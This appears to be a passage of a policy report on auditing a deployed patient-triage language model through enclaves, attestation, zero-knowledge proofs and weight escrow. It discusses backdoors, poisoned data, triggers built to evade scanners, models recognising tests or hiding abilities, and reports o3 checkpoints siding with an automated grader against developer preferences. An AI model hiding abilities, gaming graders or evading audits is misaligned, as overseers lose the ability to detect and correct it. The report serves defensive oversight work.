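Cen and Alur therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how often an auditor needs more than queries. Much of the argument that auditors often need more comes from people who audit models. Apollo's staff helped write Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper, and Apollo prepared its 2026 statement with AVERI, the organisation of Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). These auditors have relevant experience, but they also stand to gain from deeper access.

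Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible, even with deeper access.

### The least access that can answer each question

The ministry can apply Cen and Alur's principle by requesting only the access each question requires. The five levels are coarser than necessary for this. Tlaie and Farrell note that several interpretability techniques work with information from individual layers, so a developer could grant only part of the access that "de facto white-box" covers.

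| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model in use the one that passed the tests? | Black-box, with attestation | Whether the hardware is trustworthy |
| How often does it misrank ordinary patients? | Black-box, with labelled letters | Rare failures and unfamiliar kinds of letter |
| Does a patient's group change the ranking? | Black-box, with matched letters | Why the group matters |
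| Which concept inside the model causes the change? | De facto white-box | Whether the tool has isolated the right concept |
| Do the filters hide faults in the model? | Black-box with unfiltered answers, plus the program's source code | Faults that the tests do not provoke |
| Does it favour a party the auditor can name? | Black-box, preferably with raw completion | Loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances |
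| Does it have a goal nobody has guessed? | Black-box for a first search; de facto white-box and training data for a fuller one | Goals that leave no recognisable trace |
| Does a particular phrase or date change its rankings? | Black-box | Phrases that are not on the list |
| Does it have an unknown trigger with a fixed output? | Grey-box, with token probabilities and a way to start the answer | Triggers built to evade the scanner |
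| Do its written remarks about being tested change its behaviour? | Grey-box, with reasoning the auditor can read and edit | Awareness that it does not put into words |
| Does it recognise tests without saying so? | De facto white-box, with activations | How accurate the probe is |
| Is it hiding abilities? | De facto white-box, with fine-tuning | Whether the training revealed an ability or taught it |
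| Did someone poison the training data? | Outside-the-box | Poison that looks like ordinary text |
| Did the developer intend the fault? | Outside-the-box, including internal records | Anything the developer left out of the records |
| Is it free of every possible backdoor? | No level of access | – |

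## Running an internal audit without releasing the weights

To find out whether the model recognises tests without saying so or hides its abilities, an auditor has to read its activations or train a copy of it. Developers rarely allow this, because anyone who can do either on an ordinary machine can also copy the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a leading model's weights just so the evaluator could keep its test questions secret. But the enclave that keeps the weights from the ministry could also keep them from an auditor while letting the auditor's own programs run next to the model.

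### How both sides approve the code

An ordinary enclave protects its user from whoever owns the machine. In an audit, two users also need protection from each other, because the auditor wants to hide the tests and the developer wants to hide the weights. Trask and colleagues start from the Millionaires' Problem, which *Auditor in a box* traces to Andrew Yao in 1982. Two rich people want to know who has more money without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that reads both balances, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything else. Before uploading a balance, each would use attestation to check that an enclave was running this program.

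In an audit, the code may contain secrets as well as the data, because the developer's code reveals how the model works and the auditor's code reveals how the auditor scores it. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data over a network or write it somewhere another program would send it from. The other side therefore knows, without reading the hidden lines, that they cannot carry its data out of the enclave.

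PySyft, software from the non-profit organisation OpenMined, manages the exchange. For the triage model it would go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the audit, and one of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side requests an attestation report and checks the enclave's software.
3. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a dummy model or dummy tests for the other to practise on.
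4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The auditor uploads the letters and the code that analyses the answers. Everything travels encrypted.
5. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the programs.
7. The enclave sends the results to whichever side, or sides, they chose when they submitted the code.

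### The double-blind pilot

In July and August 2026, two outside evaluators used this procedure on a commercial Google model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first evaluation of its kind on a proprietary model of this class. "Double-blind" here means the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts.

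| Organisation | Part in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Google Cloud | Supplied the server and its operating system |
| AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage | Ran the first evaluation and graded the answers |
| MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks | Supplied AVERI's prompts |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ran a second evaluation with its own prompts |
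| OpenMined | Supplied PySyft |

The enclave was a virtual machine with Intel's TDX protection on the main processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Google streamed the weights into it. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted them, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade the answers. The Singapore institute tried to elicit content that would be harmful in its own country. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either evaluation.

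MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a few figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the procedure works but not whether Gemini is safe. Before an audit begins, a ministry that must answer to a committee should settle what it may publish.

A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had used the same approach without any real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was a five-row sample of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a running time of under two hours. The 2026 pilot was an advance because each side had something to lose. Google risked relatively little, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family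 and had been on general release for a year.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they took that figure from NVIDIA and did not measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing. This is likely to be true for the ministry too, at least the first time.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Google's code for running Gemini relied partly on its own private versions of standard operations, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, although the list is what stops hidden code from leaking prompts.

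The second gap was the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody else can compile an identical copy. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, whereas the design has each participant do its own checking.

These gaps matter more because Google owned both the server and the model in the pilot. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy because the cloud provider and the chipmaker would have to collude to break it, but AVERI relied on Google's software and services for protection against Google. There is no sign that Google abused this. The arrangement protects well against accidental leaks of prompts into training data, which is the problem Trask and colleagues stress, but less well against a model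 owner determined to cheat.

In the pilot, AVERI and the Singapore institute had only black-box access. They could send secret questions and read the answers, but could not see activations or gradients. The ministry can already question the model in secret on its own servers if it closes the network connections. A regulator would gain more from the arrangement, because it could keep its letters secret from both the developer and the ministry and reuse them elsewhere.

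### The glass-box proposal

The seven steps allow the auditor's program to read activations as well as send prompts, if the developer approves. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes "de facto glass-box evaluation", in which the model runs in an enclave and a standard interface gives the auditor analytical signals but never the weights. Everything that leaves the enclave passes through a controlled exit. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

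Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Tlaie and Farrell have both worked, has developed an architecture along the same lines. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe it. Their company, Tinfoil, provided the enclave platform for Pour Demain's trial, so they have an interest in its success. The auditor would get four kinds of signal:

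- **Activation capture** copies out the values a layer computes. An auditor could use them to build a probe for unstated awareness of being tested.
- **Representation steering** changes the activations while the model runs. If suppressing the signs of test awareness changed the rankings, the earlier test results would be suspect.
- **Expert-routing analysis** applies to models made of many sub-networks, or experts, of which only a few process each token. It records which ones. If letters that mention one insurer always went to an unusual expert, the auditor would want to know why.
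- **Input gradients** show which parts of a letter have the most influence on the ranking.

Fine-tuning is not on this list, so a ministry worried about hidden abilities should ask for it separately.

### How internal signals can leak the weights

The developer has good reason to want a controlled exit. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of activations by a table of weights:

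y = Wx

Here x is the list that goes in, W is the table and y is the list that comes out. Someone who knows x and y for enough different inputs can solve for W, much as a pupil solves simultaneous equations. If x contains d numbers, then d independent examples are enough:

W = YX⁻¹

Each example supplies one column of X and one column of Y. If d is 8,192 and y is equally long, the table holds 67 million weights. Each token in a letter provides one example, so 17 letters of 500 tokens would be enough to calculate them all. Rounding errors would mean more letters were needed, and other steps in a real layer would complicate the calculation. Still, an auditor who could record the values on both sides of every table could rebuild much of the model from a modest number of letters.

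Gradients can reveal even more. If the last step of a model computes a score as w · x, the gradient of that score with respect to x is w, so a single gradient reveals every weight in that step. Each steering test also leaks some information about the weights, because when the auditor adds a chosen vector v to the activations, the output of the next weight matrix, W, changes by Wv.

A model's ordinary answers also reveal some information about its weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists extracting a model through prompts as a gap in its enclave design. Internal signals increase the risk of extraction because they are more numerous and more precise than answers.

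### Limiting what leaves the enclave

The simplest protection is to run the analysis where the weights are held and release only the result. A probe for test awareness reduces thousands of activations to a single score, so the interface can release one number per letter. For gradients, it could return the five words that most influenced a ranking, without the gradient values.

The developer can also refuse to release the values on both sides of the same table, round the numbers, or add random noise. If the enclave adds fresh noise each time, an auditor can submit the same letter 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise by a factor of ten, so the exit must also limit repeated queries.

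A cap on total output is cruder but gives a firm guarantee:

information gained about the weights ≤ number of bits that leave

This holds however clever the auditor's program is, as long as nothing leaks another way, such as through the timing of the answers. It also deals with a weakness in the approved-list method, which prevents hidden code from opening a network connection but does not stop a dishonest auditor from disguising weights as "scores" in the agreed result.

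A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 GB. If it has 80 layers that each output 8,192 two-byte values per token, a single 500-token letter produces about 655 MB of activations, and 214 letters produce as much data as the model itself. A four-byte probe score for each of a million letters comes to only 4 MB, or 0.003% of the model's size. A developer could reasonably refuse to release the activations but agree to release the scores.

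Even a small leak can matter to the developer, though. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that the size of the weights or serving code can itself be highly sensitive, and a few bytes would be enough to reveal either size.

A tight cap on released data also makes the audit worse. Releasing only averages would have hidden two of the three saboteurs in Anthropic's trial, which were identified from their worst transcripts. The rules should let the auditor choose a few hundred full transcripts to release, which take up little space as plain text.

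Auditors also need to explore, since they rarely know in advance which signal will matter. Apollo faces a similar problem in a proposal for studying models during training. According to MINT Research, Apollo would have its evaluators work on machines that the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave. The drawback is that the developer might then be able to watch what they examine.

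*Auditor in a box* discusses replacing the human intermediary with a trusted language model inside the enclave. Such a model could read every activation and release only a verdict, so almost nothing would leak. But both sides would have to trust its judgement, and the investigator agent in AuditBench often misread good evidence. For now, it would be safer to use one to choose which transcripts a person reads.

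### How much slower an internal audit runs

Pour Demain tested part of its architecture on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It read the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed this work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model in an enclave.

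The tool itself adds little to the enclave's overhead. The main processor normally sends the graphics processor hundreds of instructions to produce one token. Software can record this sequence once and replay it with a single instruction, but a replay skips the code that copies out the activations, so the tool turns recording off. Each instruction then crosses the link between the two processors separately, and in an enclave that link is encrypted.

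| Set-up | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

These timings seem to come from a second model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma list GLM-5.1's slowdowns separately, as 6.7% in normal operation and 33.4% with the tool.

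The percentages compare the same tool inside and outside an enclave, which helps in judging enclaves but not in planning this audit, because the ministry's model already runs in one. On the timings in the table, reading its activations would lengthen each query from 0.494 to 2.168 seconds, about 4.4 times as long. A million letters that took a weekend would take about nine days. Most of that delay comes from turning the recording off, so it would occur without an enclave too. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggested turning it off only for the layers under study, which nobody had yet tried.

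### Tying an audit result to the model in use

The committee needs to know that the model an auditor examined is the one that ranks patients. Attestable Audits, the design by Schnabl and colleagues, builds this link into the audit:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. A fresh enclave loads both, along with the encrypted weights. It runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither the test code nor the model can tamper with the rest of the software.
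3. The enclave produces one overall result and signs a statement that links it to hashes of the weights, the test code and the data. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When the model goes into service, its enclave refuses to load weights whose hash differs from the one in the log.
5. As in Bicakci's design, the enclave signs each answer. The signed record includes the model's hash and the audit result.

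A family that received a signed ranking could show that the audited version produced it, without anyone publishing the weights or the test letters. The log also stops a developer from using one version's score to sell another. This is a realistic worry. Trask and colleagues cite research in which a leading lab tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no access to a graphics processor. They ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor.

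| | Main processor, in enclave | Main processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The prototype costs about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, but that matches the main processor without an enclave, and the enclave more than doubles the cost.

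Even the prototype is affordable for a small audit. If the ministry tested 3,000 letters and each answer ran to 100 tokens, the prototype would take about 45 hours and cost $17, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents on the graphics processor. These figures are also out of date. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a protected graphics processor to cost perhaps five times as much as normal running, but Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) have since measured a low single-digit percentage slowdown on suitably configured NVIDIA B200 chips.

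Compression is a more lasting concern. The design lets a developer audit a compressed copy and record in the log that it came from the full model. That record proves the copy's origin but not that it behaves the same way, and a backdoor could work in one version and fail in the other. Since protected graphics processors can run much larger models, the ministry should insist on an audit of the exact version it uses.

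The parties can repeat the audit in enclaves from several vendors to rely less on any one chipmaker. An attacker would then have to break every enclave to forge the result, but only one to steal the weights and the tests, so the developer may well object.

### Proving a result without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. It relies on mathematics, so the auditor does not have to trust a chip or the people who guard it. In principle, a developer could prove that its model ranked 98% of an agreed set of letters correctly without revealing the weights.

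*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to training with a system called ZKAudit, which has three main parts.

To commit to the data and weights, the developer publishes a hash of every training example before training and a hash of the finished weights afterwards. If it later swapped either one, the hashes would no longer match.

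Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the developer feeds the model some examples and adjusts the weights. To give a **proof of training**, the developer produces a proof for each step that the new weights follow from the old ones and the committed data. Anyone can check these proofs at any time.

**The developer can prove the result of an agreed calculation.** The auditor names a function F(data, weights). The developer computes it and publishes the result, with a proof that the calculation used the committed data and weights. For the triage model, F might count the training documents that mention a certain insurer next to the word "urgent".

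Unlike the evaluators in the double-blind pilot, the auditor has to show the developer the calculation. This does less harm because the developer committed to the weights before seeing the calculation and cannot adapt them to it. But the auditor could not keep the test secret for the next version.

Checking a proof takes about ten milliseconds. Producing one is the expensive part:

| What Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved | Type of model | Cost |
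|---|---|---|
| Where an item ranks among recommendations, to within 5% | Film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1% | Film recommender | $10.59 |
| How similar 1,020 training images are to a copyright holder's work | Image classifier | $108 |
| Correct training, within 1% of normal accuracy | Image classifier | From $282 |
| How the results change after retraining with altered inputs or settings | Film recommender | $8,456 |

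The models were tiny compared with language models. The image classifiers were from the MobileNet v2 family, whose standard version has about 3.5 million weights. A model with 70 billion weights is 20,000 times larger. At the highest precision, proving a training step on a single image took 328 seconds. At that rate, one pass through the 15,557 photographs in the experiment's skin-disease dataset would take about 59 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. The experiments also started with models that other people had already trained. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their most expensive audit would cost only 0.07% as much as the average financial audit of a large American company, but auditing a language model could cost far more.

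Proving a test result takes much less computation than proving the training, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues leave proofs of training for language models to future work. The system mentioned earlier for models with 13 billion weights needs up to 15 minutes per token. If the triage model answered with a single token, proofs for 3,000 letters would take up to 31 days on one machine. That is slow, but a developer could do it once for each major version.

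ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. A more serious limitation for the ministry is that it doesn't protect against poisoned data. The proof shows that the model was trained on the committed examples, and it is still valid if an outsider or the developer planted a trigger in some of them. The auditor can use F to search the data for a suspicious phrase, but has to know which phrase to look for.

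### Why the proof must cover the random numbers

Training depends on random numbers, which usually determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If a proof shows only that the developer calculated each step correctly, the developer can supply any numbers and the proof will still be valid.

The random Fourier features backdoor exploits this freedom, so a developer could plant one and still publish a valid proof of every training step.

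Cruder cheating would also pass. A developer could train a thousand models from different starting weights and deliver the one that happened to favour a certain hospital group. It could also steer a model by choosing the order of clean training examples. ZKAudit prevents the reordering by taking the order from a public source of timestamped random bits. The starting weights must also come from such a source unless training begins from a public model, in which case the proof does not cover that model's own training.

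The developer and the regulator could also generate the numbers together:

1. The developer commits to the data and the training program. It picks a secret random number, r₁, and publishes its hash.
2. The regulator then announces its own random number, r₂.
3. The developer reveals r₁, and both sides calculate the seed: s = r₁ ⊕ r₂.
4. The training program derives all its random numbers from s, and the proof covers that derivation.

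The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. The developer cannot change r₁ after it sees r₂, because the hash would no longer match. As long as one side picked its number at random and kept it secret until the other side's number was fixed, neither can control s. The regulator should record every request for an r₂, because a developer could otherwise abandon any run whose seed it disliked and ask for another.

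This has to happen before training. If the ministry has already received the model, an auditor can only hope that the developer kept its data, random numbers and intermediate versions.

Another reason to keep intermediate versions is that a proof of training shows that the calculation was correct but not what tendencies the model picked up along the way. According to MINT Research, Apollo argues that signs of deception may appear partway through training and disappear before release, and it wants outside evaluators to examine saved versions. In one of Apollo's tests on a training run of OpenAI's o3, an earlier version sided with the automated grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. An enclave could host saved versions in the same way as the final one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware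 that could prove a developer had run agreed tests at regular intervals during training.

### Setting up the audit for the triage model

Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for a thorough internal audit of a large language model, so the ministry's auditor would have to use an enclave and place some trust in its hardware. The auditor also has to choose where to run it. If the enclave is on the ministry's servers, patients' letters stay on the premises, and the developer takes little extra risk because its weights are already there. If it is on the developer's servers, the auditor has to trust the developer's staff not to tamper with the chips. A regulator's own site would suit an audit whose results have to convince people who trust neither side. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes three layouts that distribute trust differently, in the hope that developers will accept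 at least one.

Whichever site they choose, the preparations are much the same:

1. The auditor writes the audit program, and the developer reviews it.
2. The developer adds the program's hash to the policy of its key service, so that the audit enclave can obtain the key.
3. The auditor checks that the weights in the audit enclave have the same hash as those in the enclave that ranks patients.
4. Both sides agree on the rules for the exit: which signals may leave, how precisely, how much in total, and how many full transcripts. A filter that both have approved should enforce these rules, so that the developer does not have to read the auditor's findings to check for stolen weights.
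5. The auditor first tries the tools on two practice models in the same enclave, one with a known backdoor and one without. If the exit rules make the two look alike, the rules are too strict for the audit to be worth running.
6. After the audit, the auditor keeps the signed results and the enclave deletes everything else, including any copies it fine-tuned.

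## Arranging escrow and a right to inspect

An enclave audit works only if the developer gives the audit enclave the key. A developer that would agree to this while competing for the contract may refuse two years later, when the ministry suspects a fault. The ministry therefore needs the developer's irrevocable consent before signing the contract. One way to get it is escrow, in which the developer deposits the model with a neutral party who may use or release it only on agreed conditions.

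### From software escrow to escrow for audit

Companies have long used escrow for ordinary software. The supplier deposits its source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Agents also sell checks on the deposit, from listing the files to building the program and comparing it with the customer's copy. A customer that pays only for the file listing may not find out that the code does not build until after the supplier has gone bankrupt.

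An escrow deposit for an audit has to be usable while the developer is still in business and possibly hostile, whereas an ordinary software deposit usually isn't used until the supplier goes out of business. Nobody should receive the weights in readable form.

No developer appears to have deposited a frontier model's weights on these terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. Google's pilot that summer put a commercial model in an enclave, but only for black-box tests. A private deposit could exist without public knowledge, because developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that some developers do not disclose who their evaluators are.

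### What the developer deposits

**The weights** go in as the same encrypted file that the ministry received, together with the key.

**The software** includes the enclave program's source code and build instructions, the system prompt, the filters and the settings.

The training records include the training code, a list of the data with a hash of each document, the random numbers used in training, some intermediate versions of the model, the developer's own test results, and logs of who could alter the weights. The logs matter because a well-made backdoor may be undetectable in the weights.

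The training data may be too large to deposit, or the developer may not have the right to share it. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up roughly 60 terabytes, and some of the material may be copyrighted or personal. The developer could instead give the escrow agent only hashes of the data and let the auditor search the data itself on the developer's machines. The auditor could use the hashes to detect later changes, but not records that were false from the start, so the developer should deposit them before any dispute arises.

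### Matching the deposit to the deployed copy

A dishonest developer could deposit a clean model and ship a backdoored one. The ministry already has the encrypted weights on its disk, so it can make this much harder by giving the escrow agent a copy and leaving the developer to provide only the key.

The agent loads both into an enclave, and attestation must show that the decrypted weights there have the same hash as those in the enclave that ranks patients. Comparing the encrypted files is not quite enough, because with some encryption methods the same file can decrypt to different contents under different keys. The agent has to repeat the check for every update.

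### Who holds the key

If the agent alone held the key, one corrupt employee could steal the model. If the developer alone held it, it could block any audit. A standard cryptographic method splits the key into three shares, any two of which are enough to recover it:

share(i) = K + a × i

K is the key, written as a number, and a is a random number. The developer gets K + a, the agent gets K + 2a and the regulator gets K + 3a. If K is 12 and a is 5, these shares are 17, 22 and 27. The agent and the regulator can subtract 22 from 27 to find that a is 5, and then work out that K is 12. Real systems do this arithmetic on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about K.

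The agent and the regulator can then open the model even if the developer refuses or no longer exists. They should combine their shares of the key only inside an attested enclave, so that neither sees the whole key, and should test the shares on the day of the deposit in case the developer has supplied useless ones. A developer may object that a regulator and an agent in the same country could conspire to take its model. Choosing an agent in a country that both the developer and the regulator trust would partly address this concern.

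### Who runs the tests

The auditor writes the tests and the agent runs them. The ministry supplies letters and questions, but runs nothing on the model's internals. The developer may review the auditor's code by a set deadline, but only for ways it could leak the weights.

The agent should also keep the logs, which would reconcile two conflicting recommendations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries to catch theft. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer cannot observe the tests. An agent with no stake in the results can check the logs for theft without showing the developer the queries.

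### What the ministry learns, and what follows a finding

After each audit, the ministry should receive a signed statement that identifies the model version by its hash and lists the auditor's questions, access and conclusions, along with anything the auditor could not determine. The full report, with details that could help someone copy or attack the model, should go to the regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division, and would have an audit's certificate lapse automatically when the conditions behind it change.

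If the auditor finds a dangerous fault, the ministry needs to know within hours which patients it affects, so that clinicians can rank them without the model. The technical explanation can come later. The agent should also warn other customers who run the same version.

The developer usually has to know as well, because only it can repair the weights, but it need not know everything at once. When the UK inspected Huawei's telecoms equipment, it reserved the right to withhold full details of a nationally significant flaw from the company while protecting UK networks. Commsrisk quotes the oversight board as saying this happened in 2019. For the triage model, a delay makes most sense if the auditor suspects that someone at the developer planted the fault, because the regulator could then secure the training records before that person learned of the finding. Any repaired version needs a new deposit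 and a new audit.

### Escrow, on-site inspection and remote access

In an on-site inspection, the auditor works at the developer's offices, often on the developer's own computers. With remote access, the auditor uses an interface to a model on the developer's servers. Nobody has published a cost comparison with escrow, so the first row below is a judgement.

| | Escrow | On-site inspection | Remote access |
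|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | High at the start, for the agent, secure machines and key arrangements; lower for repeat audits | Staff time and travel for every visit | Lowest once the interface exists |
| **Risk of a leak** | Creates another place to attack | Weights stay put, but visitors see confidential material | Weights stay put, but signals can leak and thieves can steal passwords |
| **Independence** | Highest, because the developer cannot block or watch the tests | The developer controls the machines and can prepare for the visit | The developer can watch, slow down or end the tests |

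An extra copy of the weights is a serious drawback for the developer because it could leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An escrow agent would hold only an encrypted copy, but one agent serving several developers would be a tempting target for attackers.

Escrow cannot replace a visit, because an auditor investigating a suspected backdoor would want to interview the engineers who know why a dataset changed. The ministry should ask for both escrow of the weights and the right to visit the developer to inspect records and interview staff. If it can have only one arrangement, remote access with the hash check is the easiest to obtain, though the developer could still end it.

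### What the Huawei centre could and could not assure

Britain has already tried permanent inspection of a supplier it did not fully trust, the Chinese company Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine the company's equipment for UK telecoms networks, including its source code. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. The government vetted the centre's staff of about 40 to the level it requires of intelligence officers. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

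The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. A year later, in the Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the assurance was "only limited". It was still limited in the Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), which explains why in unusual detail.

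In 2018 the inspectors completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

But after eight years they still could not confirm that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. They tried to check this for four products and found build machines that still held files from earlier builds, and tools that could produce a different program from the same source. The board added that even a perfect match "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". By the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied eight builds that the centre could link to their source.

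The ministry has the opposite problem, because matching is easy but nobody can read weights as the Banbury staff read code.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* shows how much the centre depended on the company it inspected. A contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Huawei delivered hardware late for six of nine requests, although the board found no harm to the centre's work. American sanctions on Huawei also affected the centre, which had to move into a separate company to keep operating.

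Public reporting stopped while the equipment was still in use. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* describes how reports after 2021 remained unpublished. The government later closed the oversight committee and replaced it with what it called "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. If a committee wants to keep receiving reports on the triage model, the contract or the law should require their publication.

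### Proposed levels of access

Developers and auditors often use "appropriate access" to mean different things, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The levels are meant for testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, but they could also work in a contract.

- **AL1** provides black-box access, including to versions without safety training, plus the model's written reasoning and basic information about its training.
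- **AL2** adds token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the auditor's data, and fuller information about settings and earlier tests.
- **AL3** adds activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning, a detailed account of the training data and full internal test reports.

Evaluators get at least 20 working days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. In practice, outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers now.

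The ministry should not simply write "AL3" into its contract, because the developer and the auditor could sign that clause and expect different things. Charnock and colleagues explain that an interface can provide much of the access AL3 describes while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same labels but define AL3 as including the weights.

RUSI's access and risk matrix helps explain what developers fear about each kind of access. Hurel and colleagues rated the risks as low, medium or high, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Some of their ratings follow, with a dash where they gave none.

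| Access | Theft of the model | Learning enough to rebuild it | Tampering | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |

Even queries carry some risk, because a customer can train a rival model on the answers. The developer of the triage model already accepted that risk by delivering a copy the ministry can query without limit. Changing the internals has the worst ratings overall, but an auditor who fine-tunes a temporary copy in escrow cannot affect the model that ranks patients. The matrix also puts reading the weights and reading activations in one row, although an enclave can let an auditor read activations without reading the weights.

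These are expert opinions, not measured frequencies. Google funded the study, which leaves out access by regulators.

### Proposed levels of assurance

More access does not automatically justify more confidence, since an auditor who can see every activation may still rely on the developer's account of the training. Brundage and colleagues use four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. The costs are their rough estimates for auditing a leading AI company.

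| Level | Typical audit | Estimated cost | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box tests with token probabilities, over weeks or a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says is true |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box tests, interviews and samples of records, over months | $1 million or more | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
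| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, over several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, surprise inspections and hardware tests | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

AAL-2 would suit a ministry worried about carelessness or unintended bias, but it would not settle a suspicion that the developer planted a backdoor, because at that level the auditor assumes the developer is acting in good faith. An audit of one sealed model should cost less than an audit of a whole company, though probably still too much for a small ministry. Several customers of the same version could share one audit, because they can check that their hashes match.

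### What the law gives a regulator now

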